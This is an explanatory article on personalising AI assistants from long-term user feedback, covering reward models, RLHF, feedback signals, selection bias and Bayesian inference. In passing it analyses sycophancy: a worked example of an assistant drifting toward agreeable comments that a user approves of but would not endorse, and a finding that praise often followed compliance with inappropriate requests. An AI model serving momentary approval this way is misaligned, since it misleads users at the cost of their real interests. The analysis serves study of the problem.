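# Learning Which Responses Suit a User from Long-Term Interaction

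## What it means to learn which responses suit a person

An AI assistant that talks with the same person for months can adapt its responses to that person. It can learn from the ratings they give, the wishes they state, the requests they rephrase, and when they come back. Each of these is a feedback signal, meaning anything a user does that indicates how well a response suited them. Large language models learn their general manner largely from other people's judgements, often those of paid workers who compare answers to prompts that someone else wrote. Learning from long-term interaction starts with that general manner and adjusts it for one user. This matters in practice now that assistants keep memories of their users between conversations.

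Ana, a hypothetical user, sends an assistant drafts of her essays for comment about forty times from January to June. The comments can be short or long, and they can focus on the draft's strengths or go straight to its weaknesses. Ana has never said which she wants, and she is not sure herself whether she prefers praise or criticism. An exchange is one message from Ana and the assistant's response, and a session is one continuous conversation of one or more exchanges.

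### From a preference to a score

A preference over responses is a comparison: for the same draft, Ana would rather have comment a than comment b. To train a system on such comparisons, engineers turn them into numbers. A reward model reads a request and a response and returns a single score, a prediction of how highly people will rate that response. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

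P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a short comment scores 3 for Ana and a long one scores 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-2)), or about 0.88, so she picks the short comment about 88 times in 100. With equal scores the probability is one half, and with a difference of 4 it is 0.98. Only the difference matters, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same probability as 3 and 1, so a score of 3 does not measure how satisfied Ana is.

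In training, engineers start with the choices people made and use the formula to look for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. If Ana picks the short comment, the penalty is 0.13; if she picks the long one, it is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together.

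The formula is a convenience and doesn't require Ana to score responses numerically in her head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The scores reflect whatever people paid attention to in the responses they happened to compare, so scores for responses unlike those are extrapolations.

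Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the assistant itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Developers have since added other kinds of training, but according to Lambert, RLHF and related methods remain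 the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to put into words.

### One score for people who disagree

The standard method does not record who made each choice. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model on the choices of all their contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Suppose seven in ten users share Ana's taste for short comments, with a score difference of 2, and the other three have the same difference in favour of long ones. Across all users, the short comment wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 of the comparisons, or about 65%. A single reward model fits that figure with a score difference of 0.63, a weak preference that describes none of these users, since they all have strong ones. RLHF then pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring short comments for everyone, including the three in ten who would reject them 88% of the time.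 If the users were evenly split, the difference would be zero and the reward model would score short and long comments equally. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, finds a similar problem in how people use rating scales, where pooling fits an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reward models on a dataset in which half the users preferred to talk about dogs and half about cats. The pooled reward model predicted the right choice 44% of the time, which is chance within the margin of error. Models that also received evidence about the individual user, such as a list of past choices or a written summary, reached 100% or nearly 100%. Real people's choices were much harder to predict. On PRISM, a collection of conversations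 with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the pooled model scored 59.8% and the best personalised one 62.9%, after training on five conversations per user and predicting choices in a sixth. A pooled model must get some users wrong when their preferences conflict, but personalising from a handful of conversations has so far brought only a small gain.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' tastes from their choices between responses. A user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the one without. Users were similarly divided over links, emoji, hedging and bold type, but less so over length. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a wider split on something close to length. They had a language model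 read users' past conversations with ChatGPT and summarise what each user seemed to want. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36.0% favoured concise answers, 49.9% expansive ones and 14.1% neither. The two studies' methods differ too much to tell from these figures how common Ana's taste is. By either study's estimates, an assistant tuned to average tastes would give many users responses that don't suit them.

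Averaging also loses the strength of a preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response ranks high if people often prefer it to the alternatives, regardless of how much each person cares. Their example is an assistant for college applicants, used mostly by people from well-off families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer applicants lose advice on how to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that no deterministic method can always recover the true average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

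A single model trained with RLHF is not guaranteed to be the best one for people on average. RLHF serves what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, they compared the highest average satisfaction an assistant could achieve with the average that RLHF delivers. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows at least in proportion to how reliably users pick the response they value more, and exponentially when training must also keep the assistant close to its starting point, as it normally does. These results bound the worst case and do not measure any deployed assistant.

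A larger reward model does not reliably help either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models predict the preferences of particular users. The best system, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% in every domain, and in one model family the version with 7 billion parameters beat the version with 20 billion throughout. The paper attributes the shortfall to general supervision in training failing to capture what particular users want, and it proposes training objectives designed for preferences that differ from person to person.

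### One exchange, one session, many sessions

Suppose the assistant returns a long comment and Ana asks for a shorter one. The assistant can learn from that one exchange only that the comment was too long for this draft on this day, since Ana may have wanted a shorter one because she was reading on a train.

A whole session gives more evidence than a single exchange. If Ana asks for cuts three times in an afternoon, the assistant probably hasn't misunderstood her. But her deadline, draft and mood stay roughly the same throughout, so the assistant cannot tell whether she generally likes shorter text or only needed it that afternoon. Sessions also tend to be short. The ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues studied averaged 2.54 turns.

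Over many sessions, the assistant sees Ana in different circumstances and might find that she wants short comments on sentences and long ones on structure. Jin and colleagues saw similar patterns, such as users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick takeaways in everyday advice. They also saw other users whose needs changed over time. In later sessions, the assistant can also learn what happened to an essay after it was commented on, which is unlikely to come up in a single session.

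One-off personalisation uses a fixed profile, a settings page or a single session to adapt to a user, and does not revise the result. Continual personalisation gathers evidence over many sessions and keeps revising its user model, the stored estimate of what the user prefers. Even a profile built from a year of conversations is one-off if the system never updates it.

If Ana ticks "brief" and "encouraging" on a settings page in January, the assistant can use those preferences from the first day, and she knows exactly what she told it. This may be all she needs if her preferences are simple and stable. But the page cannot capture exceptions she didn't think of in January, and the setting will still be "encouraging" in April even if by then she wants to hear the worst. A continual system can learn both the exceptions and the change, but it will make some wrong guesses or ask some questions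 while it learns.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user named Kate and her drinks. On the first day, the assistant asks what she likes and stores "Coke". On the second day, it brings Coke, and Kate explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day, it brings tea, but her taste has moved to coffee, and she corrects it again. Asking beforehand helps when the user model is missing a preference, because the system can detect the gap, but not when a stored preference is outdated, because the system then has no reason to ask.

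Liang and colleagues measure this by counting errors. The system makes an error whenever its action differs from the best one under the user's true preferences at that moment. If those preferences change at most K times over T interactions, a system that takes no feedback after acting can make errors in proportion to T, while one that updates after its first error following each change makes at most about K. If Ana changes her mind once, at the start of April, the system that updates makes about one unwelcome comment and the other makes perhaps twenty.

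However, the proof assumes that the user's feedback reveals the correct action. That is reasonable for drinks, because Kate can tell whether she got the right one when she sees the cup. But when Ana reads comments on an essay that no editor has seen yet, she may not know which comment is right.

### What Ana likes now and what she would endorse later

In March the assistant sends Ana a warm comment on her essay. She thanks it and gives the comment the top rating. The comment doesn't mention a gap in her argument, and in May a magazine rejects the essay because of that gap. Ana then wishes the assistant had pointed it out.

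Ana's thanks in March were a momentary reaction, which is how a user responds to an answer before knowing its consequences. Her view in May is much closer to a considered preference, which is what a user would endorse after reflection and with knowledge of how things turned out. Her March rating was sincere, but at that point it could only reflect how the comment felt to read.

Considered preferences do not always favour blunt criticism. If a blunt comment in February had led Ana to abandon a promising draft, she might conclude on reflection that she had needed encouragement. Ratings and considered preferences will usually agree on some features, probably including length, since a reader can tell at once that a comment is too long to finish. But while a system can count ratings, it can only estimate considered preferences, because they depend on what someone would endorse under conditions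 that may never arise.

The distinction is older than AI assistants. Lambert traces it through economics, where some authors hold that people have preferences about their own preferences, and where a person's choices need not match what they judge to be better. In 2022, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Ouyang and colleagues similarly distinguished between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. They said they trained towards inferred intentions "for simplicity". They also noted that a company deploying a model may want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which users may not want.

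Learning what suits Ana therefore involves estimating her preferences from scattered, noisy signals and deciding which of them to serve, when the comment she enjoys in March is one she would reject in May. More sessions help with the estimation but do not by themselves help with the decision. Forty top ratings for praise would establish very precisely that Ana enjoys praise, but not whether she is better off with it, and studies have found gaps between approval and benefit in practice. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), whose reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, argues that the person concerned should ideally be the judge. That rules out relying on the average rater, but leaves open whether to follow Ana's judgement in March or in May.

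## What users' reactions reveal and what they hide

The assistant has to infer Ana's judgements from what she types and does. Her feedback is explicit when she means to judge a response, such as by clicking a thumbs-up or writing that she wants shorter comments. Implicit feedback comes from things she does for other reasons, such as rephrasing a question she has already asked. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but people give very little of it.

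### Ratings, stated wishes and corrections

A rating is the most direct feedback an assistant can get, because it arrives within seconds and applies to one response, but users rarely give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a chat assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated the response in about 0.6% of exchanges, or roughly one rating for every two developers over that time. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. Meta has found that emoji reactions, a similar signal, are also rare.

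A rating also leaves out the reason for it. Hong and colleagues had a language model label what had gone wrong in 1,000 poorly received responses, and people then checked the categories. The most common problems were wordiness, at 34.3%, and leaving the task incomplete, at 24.8%, while factual errors made up only 11.0%. If Ana dislikes a long comment that also misses her point, the assistant can't tell from her rating whether to write less or read more carefully.

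A stated wish, such as "keep your comments short", gives the reason directly and can apply to every later session. But the user may never think to state it. People also state rules they don't follow. In an experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), participants described which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. On this task, GPT-4 predicted participants' choices slightly worse with their written descriptions than without them, although the difference may be due to chance.

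Corrections usually come in the next message, and some are more informative than others. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good responses and asked models to repair them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback. With simulated feedback, it fixed 60% when the feedback indicated only that something was wrong, 66% when it identified the problem, and 81% when it explained the solution. So even "that's wrong" is useful if it is true, but real users can be mistaken. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

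Users who complain may still be satisfied overall. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys. Positive comments tended to accompany high scores, but many people who gave high scores also complained, probably because they hoped someone would fix the problem.

### Rephrased requests

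Users repeat or rephrase requests far more often than they rate responses. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, together more than 200 for every dislike.

Jin and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort users' messages into five groups. Conversation openers made up 27.07%, and new requests later in a conversation made up 40.40%. Another 26.51% were re-attempts with feedback, in which the user returned to the same task and added something, such as a clarification or a complaint. Re-attempts without feedback, which repeated the request and added nothing useful, made up 4.77%, and praise made up 1.25%. Re-attempts with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

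A re-attempt may mean that the answer was bad or that the first question was unclear. One WildChat user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then objected, "i said 2000 + word", though the first message hadn't included the plus sign. The assistant may have written too little, but the user had also changed the request. Other re-attempts may not be feedback at all. Someone building a fictional world asked what wearing a hood meant there, and then asked how different social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer, because it shows what that answer could have covered. The user could equally have liked the answer and wanted more.

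After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of users' messages. People who got what they wanted have often left by then, so those who remain are disproportionately people who want something changed. The high percentage therefore doesn't show that responses get worse as a conversation goes on.

Jin and colleagues' summaries of users' tastes show a split over expertise as well as length, with 59.8% of users wanting expert-level answers and 24.1% wanting answers a beginner could follow. Users were much less divided on tone. 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious and formal style, and 4.9% a casual one. The tone figures call for some caution, because a summary based only on a user's messages can easily confuse the style of the document with the style of the conversation. For example, a user who asks for a formal cover letter may still enjoy a chatty assistant.

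Counts of feedback also depend heavily on what researchers count as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which found feedback in under 4% of them. Nam and colleagues counted emotional wording and found it in about 8% of exchanges at Google, 7% negative and 1% positive. Feedback that could teach an assistant something about one user is probably more common than in these two counts but less common than in Jin and colleagues' much broader one.

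### Reuse, silence, leaving and coming back

Ana may also act on a comment. Rewriting a paragraph as the assistant suggested is arguably better evidence than a thank-you, because it takes effort. But she may not make the change for days, and if she edits in another program the assistant won't see it. Tools that complete code as a programmer types can count accepted suggestions, but a chat often has nothing for the user to accept.

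Even a recorded action can be misread. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that comments on research papers. Users voted on only 2.5% of its 27,587 comments. They also marked some comments as resolved, including 24% of those they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. Many people seem to have clicked "resolve" to get rid of a comment they disagreed with. Sharing is also ambiguous, because people share both responses they admire and responses they want to complain about.

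The most common reaction is to carry on without comment. At Google, about three quarters of messages were neutral follow-ups. Ana may move on because the comment was fine, because she gave up on it, or because she hasn't read it. Timing helps a little in telling whether she read it. Hong and colleagues treated a response as skimmed if the user's next message came within 30 seconds and in under 0.15 seconds per character of the response, which is 15 seconds for a response of 100 characters. They set these thresholds by looking at what users did just before clicking dislike. But a user who finds the answer in the first line will also reply quickly.

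Users may end a conversation because they are satisfied or because they are dissatisfied, and there is evidence for both. Jin and colleagues attribute the rarity of praise to satisfied users leaving without comment. Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints and found that when the assistant handled the complaint badly, over 83% of conversations ended immediately. Unless the user complained first, the two cases look the same in the logs. About a third of the conversations at Google consisted of a single message, so those users left no written reaction to the answer.

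It takes days or weeks to see whether a user comes back, and the result reflects everything that happened in between. Nam and colleagues compared the developers' tone over four weeks with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. Developers who sounded more positive were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation. People also return to a tool because their work requires it or they have no alternative. If Ana stops coming in June, the assistant can't tell which of its comments put her off, or whether she has just finished her essays.

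### Does it help to use what people write?

A system can learn from feedback by recording only whether the user seemed pleased, or by also using what the user asked for. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this extra information helps. They used WildChat, whose users mostly brought everyday tasks, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people compare models. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more ill-defined tasks.

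They first labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking each message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a correction, or a request for missing detail. Praise was rare. From the fifth turn onwards, 85 of the 86 WildChat messages they labelled contained feedback. When they automated the labelling, GPT-4o-mini with their best prompt found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Jin and colleagues used a different model and different categories, so their error rate may be lower, but their percentages are best treated as approximate.

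Praise was a poor guide to good behaviour. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to thank the model for complying with inappropriate requests. In many of the praised LMSYS exchanges, users were trying to get a model to do something harmful. Rewarding a model for any response that users praised would reinforce this compliance.

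Liu and colleagues therefore focused on responses that had drawn negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using only the user's original request and the other also using the rejected response and the user's feedback. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of replacements and compared them with models trained on replacements for randomly chosen responses.

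On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions written by people, training on the feedback-informed replacements gave the best score in three of four comparisons. For example, Vicuna trained on WildChat scored 6.86 out of 10, compared with 6.38 without the content of the feedback and 6.19 with random responses. But on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, the feedback-informed replacements gave the worst score of the three in all four comparisons. Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 before training to 24.5 with LMSYS data and 23.4 with WildChat data.

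Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Targeted corrections may help only with easy tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring instead. They asked models to revise responses that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. According to an automated check, seeing the complaint raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, they asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the one that had solved the problem only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.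 Language models also scored MT-Bench and WildBench, so those scores may have missed real improvements.

This objection weakens the negative result but doesn't overturn it. The automated check tests whether a revision addressed the complaint, so it favours revisions written with the complaint in view. On real conversations, it agreed only weakly with a human annotator. The preference for uninformed answers also doesn't easily explain why feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

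Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each piece of feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% did. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A developer training one model for everybody has good reason to discard that remark, but an assistant that will help the same user with recipes again should keep it. Liu and colleagues trained shared models and tested them on other people's questions, so their results don't settle whether a user's feedback would improve later responses to that same user.

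### The people and moments that produce feedback

Ratings would be less of a problem if they were merely rare, because a small random sample can still give a fair average. But people decide when to rate, and their reasons are connected with how good the response was. Suppose an assistant satisfies its users 80% of the time, and that satisfied users rate 1% of responses while dissatisfied users rate 10%. Out of 1,000 responses, 800 satisfy and bring in 8 positive ratings, and 200 disappoint and bring in 20 negative ones. Only 29% of the ratings are positive. In general, if q is the true share of satisfying responses, and a and b are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings, then

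share of positive ratings = qa/(qa + (1 - q)b)

Collecting ten times as many ratings would still give 29% positive. An assistant that satisfied 29% of its users would get the same result if everyone rated equally often, so we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether an assistant is bad or is good but rated more often by its dissatisfied users.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality when the estimated true figure was 83%. In their simulations, the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough prior figures for how often users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Without those figures, the corrected estimates were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

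Even the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance. Angry users dominate the feedback in Morandi and Viswanathan's account, yet *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of thumbs ratings on Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October and November 2024. Because users choose whether to rate, true satisfaction could have been higher or lower.

The same problem arises within a single user's history. If Ana thanks the assistant for kind comments and says nothing after harsh ones, her record will contain only approval of the kind comments, however useful she found the harsh ones.

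Reading a user's messages more closely recovers some of what she leaves unsaid. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had users report their own dissatisfaction, then tried to detect it from what the users wrote. Users reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases. On a scale where guessing scores 17.8 and perfect detection scores 100, the best models scored up to 15 points above guessing. Outside observers also had difficulty in a study by Hong and colleagues. Three people with years of call-centre experience read a mix of well and badly received responses and identified the user's reaction correctly 66% to 74% of the time. The best of 26 language models recognised 89% of the well-received responses but only 62% of the badly received ones.

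Knowing the person improves these guesses. Saito and colleagues found signs that a change from the user's previous message is more revealing than the message alone. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), giving an automatic evaluator a short memory of the user helped it detect dissatisfaction. If Ana usually writes three sentences, a one-word reply from her may mean that something went wrong, while the same reply means little from someone who always writes one word. An assistant needs a history of her messages to make that comparison.

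### Watching and asking

The assistant could ask Ana what she wants instead of interpreting her behaviour. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 questioned participants for up to five minutes and then predicted their choices in new cases, such as which articles they would read or when they thought it acceptable to steal bread. The study compared this with other methods across 388 participants. The questions led to better predictions than participants' own written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in every subject tested. Participants found answering no more demanding than writing a description. Questions can also bring up cases a person wouldn't have thought to mention, like the .edu address.

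Asking also has a statistical advantage. If the assistant asks at random times and Ana always answers, her answers cover ordinary sessions as well as those that annoyed or delighted her. If she ignores questions when she is busy, some of the bias returns.

People may also be willing to say more than they usually do. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability, for example, matters because a user who can't check an answer can't easily say what is wrong with it. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback through an interface designed to lower these barriers than through ordinary ChatGPT.

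But each question takes time and attention. Li and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

α × (cost to the user) + β × (mismatch with the user's own choices)

The weights α and β set how much each part matters. Their participants were paid and answered questions in one short sitting. If the assistant asks Ana about her preferences with every draft, the thirtieth question takes as much of her attention as the first but usually reduces the mismatch by much less. She may start to answer carelessly or stop answering, which also lowers the quality of the evidence.

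The timing of a question matters too. Hong and colleagues tested how models respond to users' complaints. DeepSeek-V3 was the most likely to ask what was wrong, and it tied for the lowest rate of satisfactory replies, at 3.6% compared with 12.8% for the best model. Hong and colleagues conclude that people who complain usually want the problem fixed at once. DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the older models tested, so its questions may not fully explain its low rate. Asking a clarifying question before acting is different, because the user has not yet received a bad response.

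Watching takes no effort from Ana, so it suits preferences that show in what she does, such as a preference for short comments if she keeps cutting long ones down. Asking her is more useful when her behaviour has two possible explanations that call for different responses. If she has stopped replying to criticism, she may be using it without saying so or she may be discouraged, and another month of silence wouldn't show which.

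## How evidence about one person adds up

Each of Ana's reactions is weak evidence, so the assistant has to combine many of them. Bayes' rule shows how to do this and how confident the assistant should be after each reaction.

### Combining weak reactions

Suppose the assistant wants to know whether Ana prefers short comments or long ones. It has no idea at first, so it starts with odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that her reactions point the right way 60% of the time. A reaction in favour of short comments then has a probability of 0.6 if she prefers short comments and 0.4 if she prefers long ones. The ratio of the two, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, is the likelihood ratio of that reaction, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

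new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One favourable reaction raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. An unfavourable reaction divides the odds by 1.5. After f favourable and u unfavourable reactions, the odds are 1.5^(f - u) to 1. If 7 of 10 reactions are favourable, the difference is 4 and the odds are about 5 to 1, or 84%. If 14 of 20 are favourable, the difference is 8 and the odds are about 26 to 1, or 96%. The share of favourable reactions is the same in both cases, but the odds depend only on the difference, so 52 favourable reactions out of 100 give the same odds as 7 out of 10.

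Short runs of such reactions often mislead. In a run of ten, most reactions will point the wrong way about 17% of the time. In a run of forty, one for each of Ana's drafts, that happens about 7% of the time. These figures hold only if her taste stays the same while the assistant learns it and each reaction is independent of the others.

### Ten reactions in one afternoon

Reactions within a session are rarely independent, because a single deadline can lie behind ten requests for cuts in one afternoon. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent reactions that would carry as much information:

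effective sample size = n/(1 + (n - 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reactions and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Every reaction counts in full when ρ is 0, and all of them together count as one when ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, ten reactions from the same session count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would count as just under 2, and adding more would never bring the total to 2. Ten reactions from ten separate sessions could count as the full ten if nothing else connects the sessions.

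An assistant that ignores the correlation between reactions becomes too confident. Suppose 7 of the 10 reactions that afternoon favour short comments. If the assistant treats them as independent, it calculates an 84% probability that the person prefers short comments. A rough correction scales the difference between 7 and 3 in proportion to the effective sample size, reducing it from 4 to about 0.7 and the probability to 57%.

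*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by keeping two running estimates for each user. The short-term estimate starts from zero in every session and fades as the session goes on, while the long-term estimate carries over between sessions. This keeps some of the user's mood on one afternoon out of later sessions, but ten complaints that afternoon can still move the long-term estimate ten times.

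### More data does not remove a bias

Now suppose the assistant is trying to learn whether Ana wants agreeable comments or critical ones. On reflection she wants criticism, but she approves of agreeable comments 60% of the time because they are pleasant to read. The assistant treats each approval as evidence that she wants agreeable comments and uses the same likelihood ratio as before. After 100 exchanges it has about 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals, a difference of 20. Its odds that Ana wants agreeable comments are then 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. After 200 exchanges they are about 11 million to 1.

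The assistant has measured Ana's approval rate well. More data reduces the noise in this measurement, and its standard error, or typical error, falls from 15 percentage points after 10 exchanges to 5 after 100 and 0.5 after 10,000. The assistant's mistake is in how it infers her preference from her approval. It assumes that Ana would approve of agreeable comments only 40% of the time if she wanted criticism, but the true figure is 60%. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the 100 exchanges should have left the odds at 1 to 1, and the assistant would have done better to ignore them. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how robots infer people's goals, similarly finds that assuming people are rational can give worse results than ignoring their behaviour.

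A small doubt about what Ana's approval means can greatly limit the assistant's confidence. Suppose the assistant allows a 10% chance that, if Ana wants criticism, she approves of agreeable comments 60% of the time anyway. The odds that she wants agreeable comments can then never rise above 10 to 1, however many she approves, because that possibility predicts her approvals just as well. The assistant's confidence now depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, and the assistant can't tell from her approvals whether that figure is right.

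### Starting from what other users want

So far the assistant has started from even odds, but it could use data about other users to choose a better starting point, called a prior. If seven in ten users prefer short comments, Ana's odds can start at 7 to 3. From even odds, the assistant needs eight more favourable reactions than unfavourable ones to become 95% confident that she prefers short comments, which takes forty reactions on average. From 7 to 3, it needs a margin of six, which takes about thirty. But if Ana prefers long comments, the assistant starts with odds that favour the wrong answer and needs about fifty reactions to become 95% confident of her preference. A prior reduces the number of reactions needed on average, but increases it for people with unusual tastes.

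Other users' data can also show which tastes go together. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) treats a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier ones and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer. Suppose the earlier users are Ben, who picks short comments 90% of the time, and Chloe, who picks them 30% of the time. When Ana picks a short comment, the weights change from equal to 3 to 1 in Ben's favour. If Ben also dislikes emoji and Chloe likes them, the assistant can guess that Ana dislikes them before showing her any.

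With many users, it is more practical to describe everyone by a few shared dimensions of taste. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this approach to language models. The system uses a few of a user's choices to infer a probability distribution over a hidden description of that user, and the reward model then takes the description into account. Poddar, Wan and colleagues envisaged asking each new user two to eight survey questions. In a test with two kinds of simulated user, one favouring helpful answers and the other honest ones, a small model predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

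A simpler version appears in Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They give each response a score on several shared dimensions and give each user a weight for each dimension:

score for a user = weight_1 × dimension_1 + weight_2 × dimension_2 + ...

Suppose the dimensions are brevity and warmth, and Ana's weights are 2 and 0.5. A comment that scores 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth gets 2 points from her, and one that scores 0 on brevity and 1 on warmth gets 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks the brief comment over the warm one 82% of the time. Learning Ana's taste then means estimating a few weights, whereas training a separate reward model for her would typically take thousands of comparisons. The system finds the dimensions in earlier users' choices, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Adding dimensions beyond about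 six brought little improvement.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate the weights. They tested this on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 15 more for evaluation. In the evaluation choices, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. On simulated users, the method did about as well as the older one by Poddar and colleagues after 5 answers (77% and 78%), but better after 20 (85% and 80%).

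A successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), combines the two ideas by using shared dimensions and recording how uncertain the system is about each user. The uncertainty is larger for someone who has made only three choices, and for someone whose choices conflict. In tests with one to nine earlier choices per user, the method's lead over the best competitor was largest with a single choice, at 1.9 points. But on PRISM, which contains real people's choices, it predicted 61.8% correctly overall, compared with 60.1% for a model that ignores who is choosing. Its confidence estimates improved more than its accuracy. The average gap between how sure it was and how often it was right fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

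Lee and colleagues also found that the method of Shenfeld and colleagues could make predictions less accurate. On one simulated dataset with very diverse users, it predicted new users' choices correctly 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the pooled model. A handful of answers from someone can evidently lead to worse predictions than no answers at all, if the system relies on them too heavily.

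### How much do well-chosen questions save?

An assistant can learn faster by choosing what to ask. If Ana's answers so far leave several sets of weights plausible, the most useful pair of comments to show her next is one for which those weights predict different answers. Shenfeld and colleagues chose pairs this way and needed 15 answers to match the results from more than 40 answers to random pairs. Poddar and colleagues halved the number of questions needed in simulated robot tasks.

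Later experiments found a smaller reduction in the number of questions needed. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each cared about two to four of some fifteen features, such as formality or worked examples. Their system first learned which preferences go together from complete profiles of other users, then asked each new user five questions. When a user rejected a conversational tone, for example, it asked about formal definitions next. Choosing questions this way required only about one fewer question than choosing them at random.

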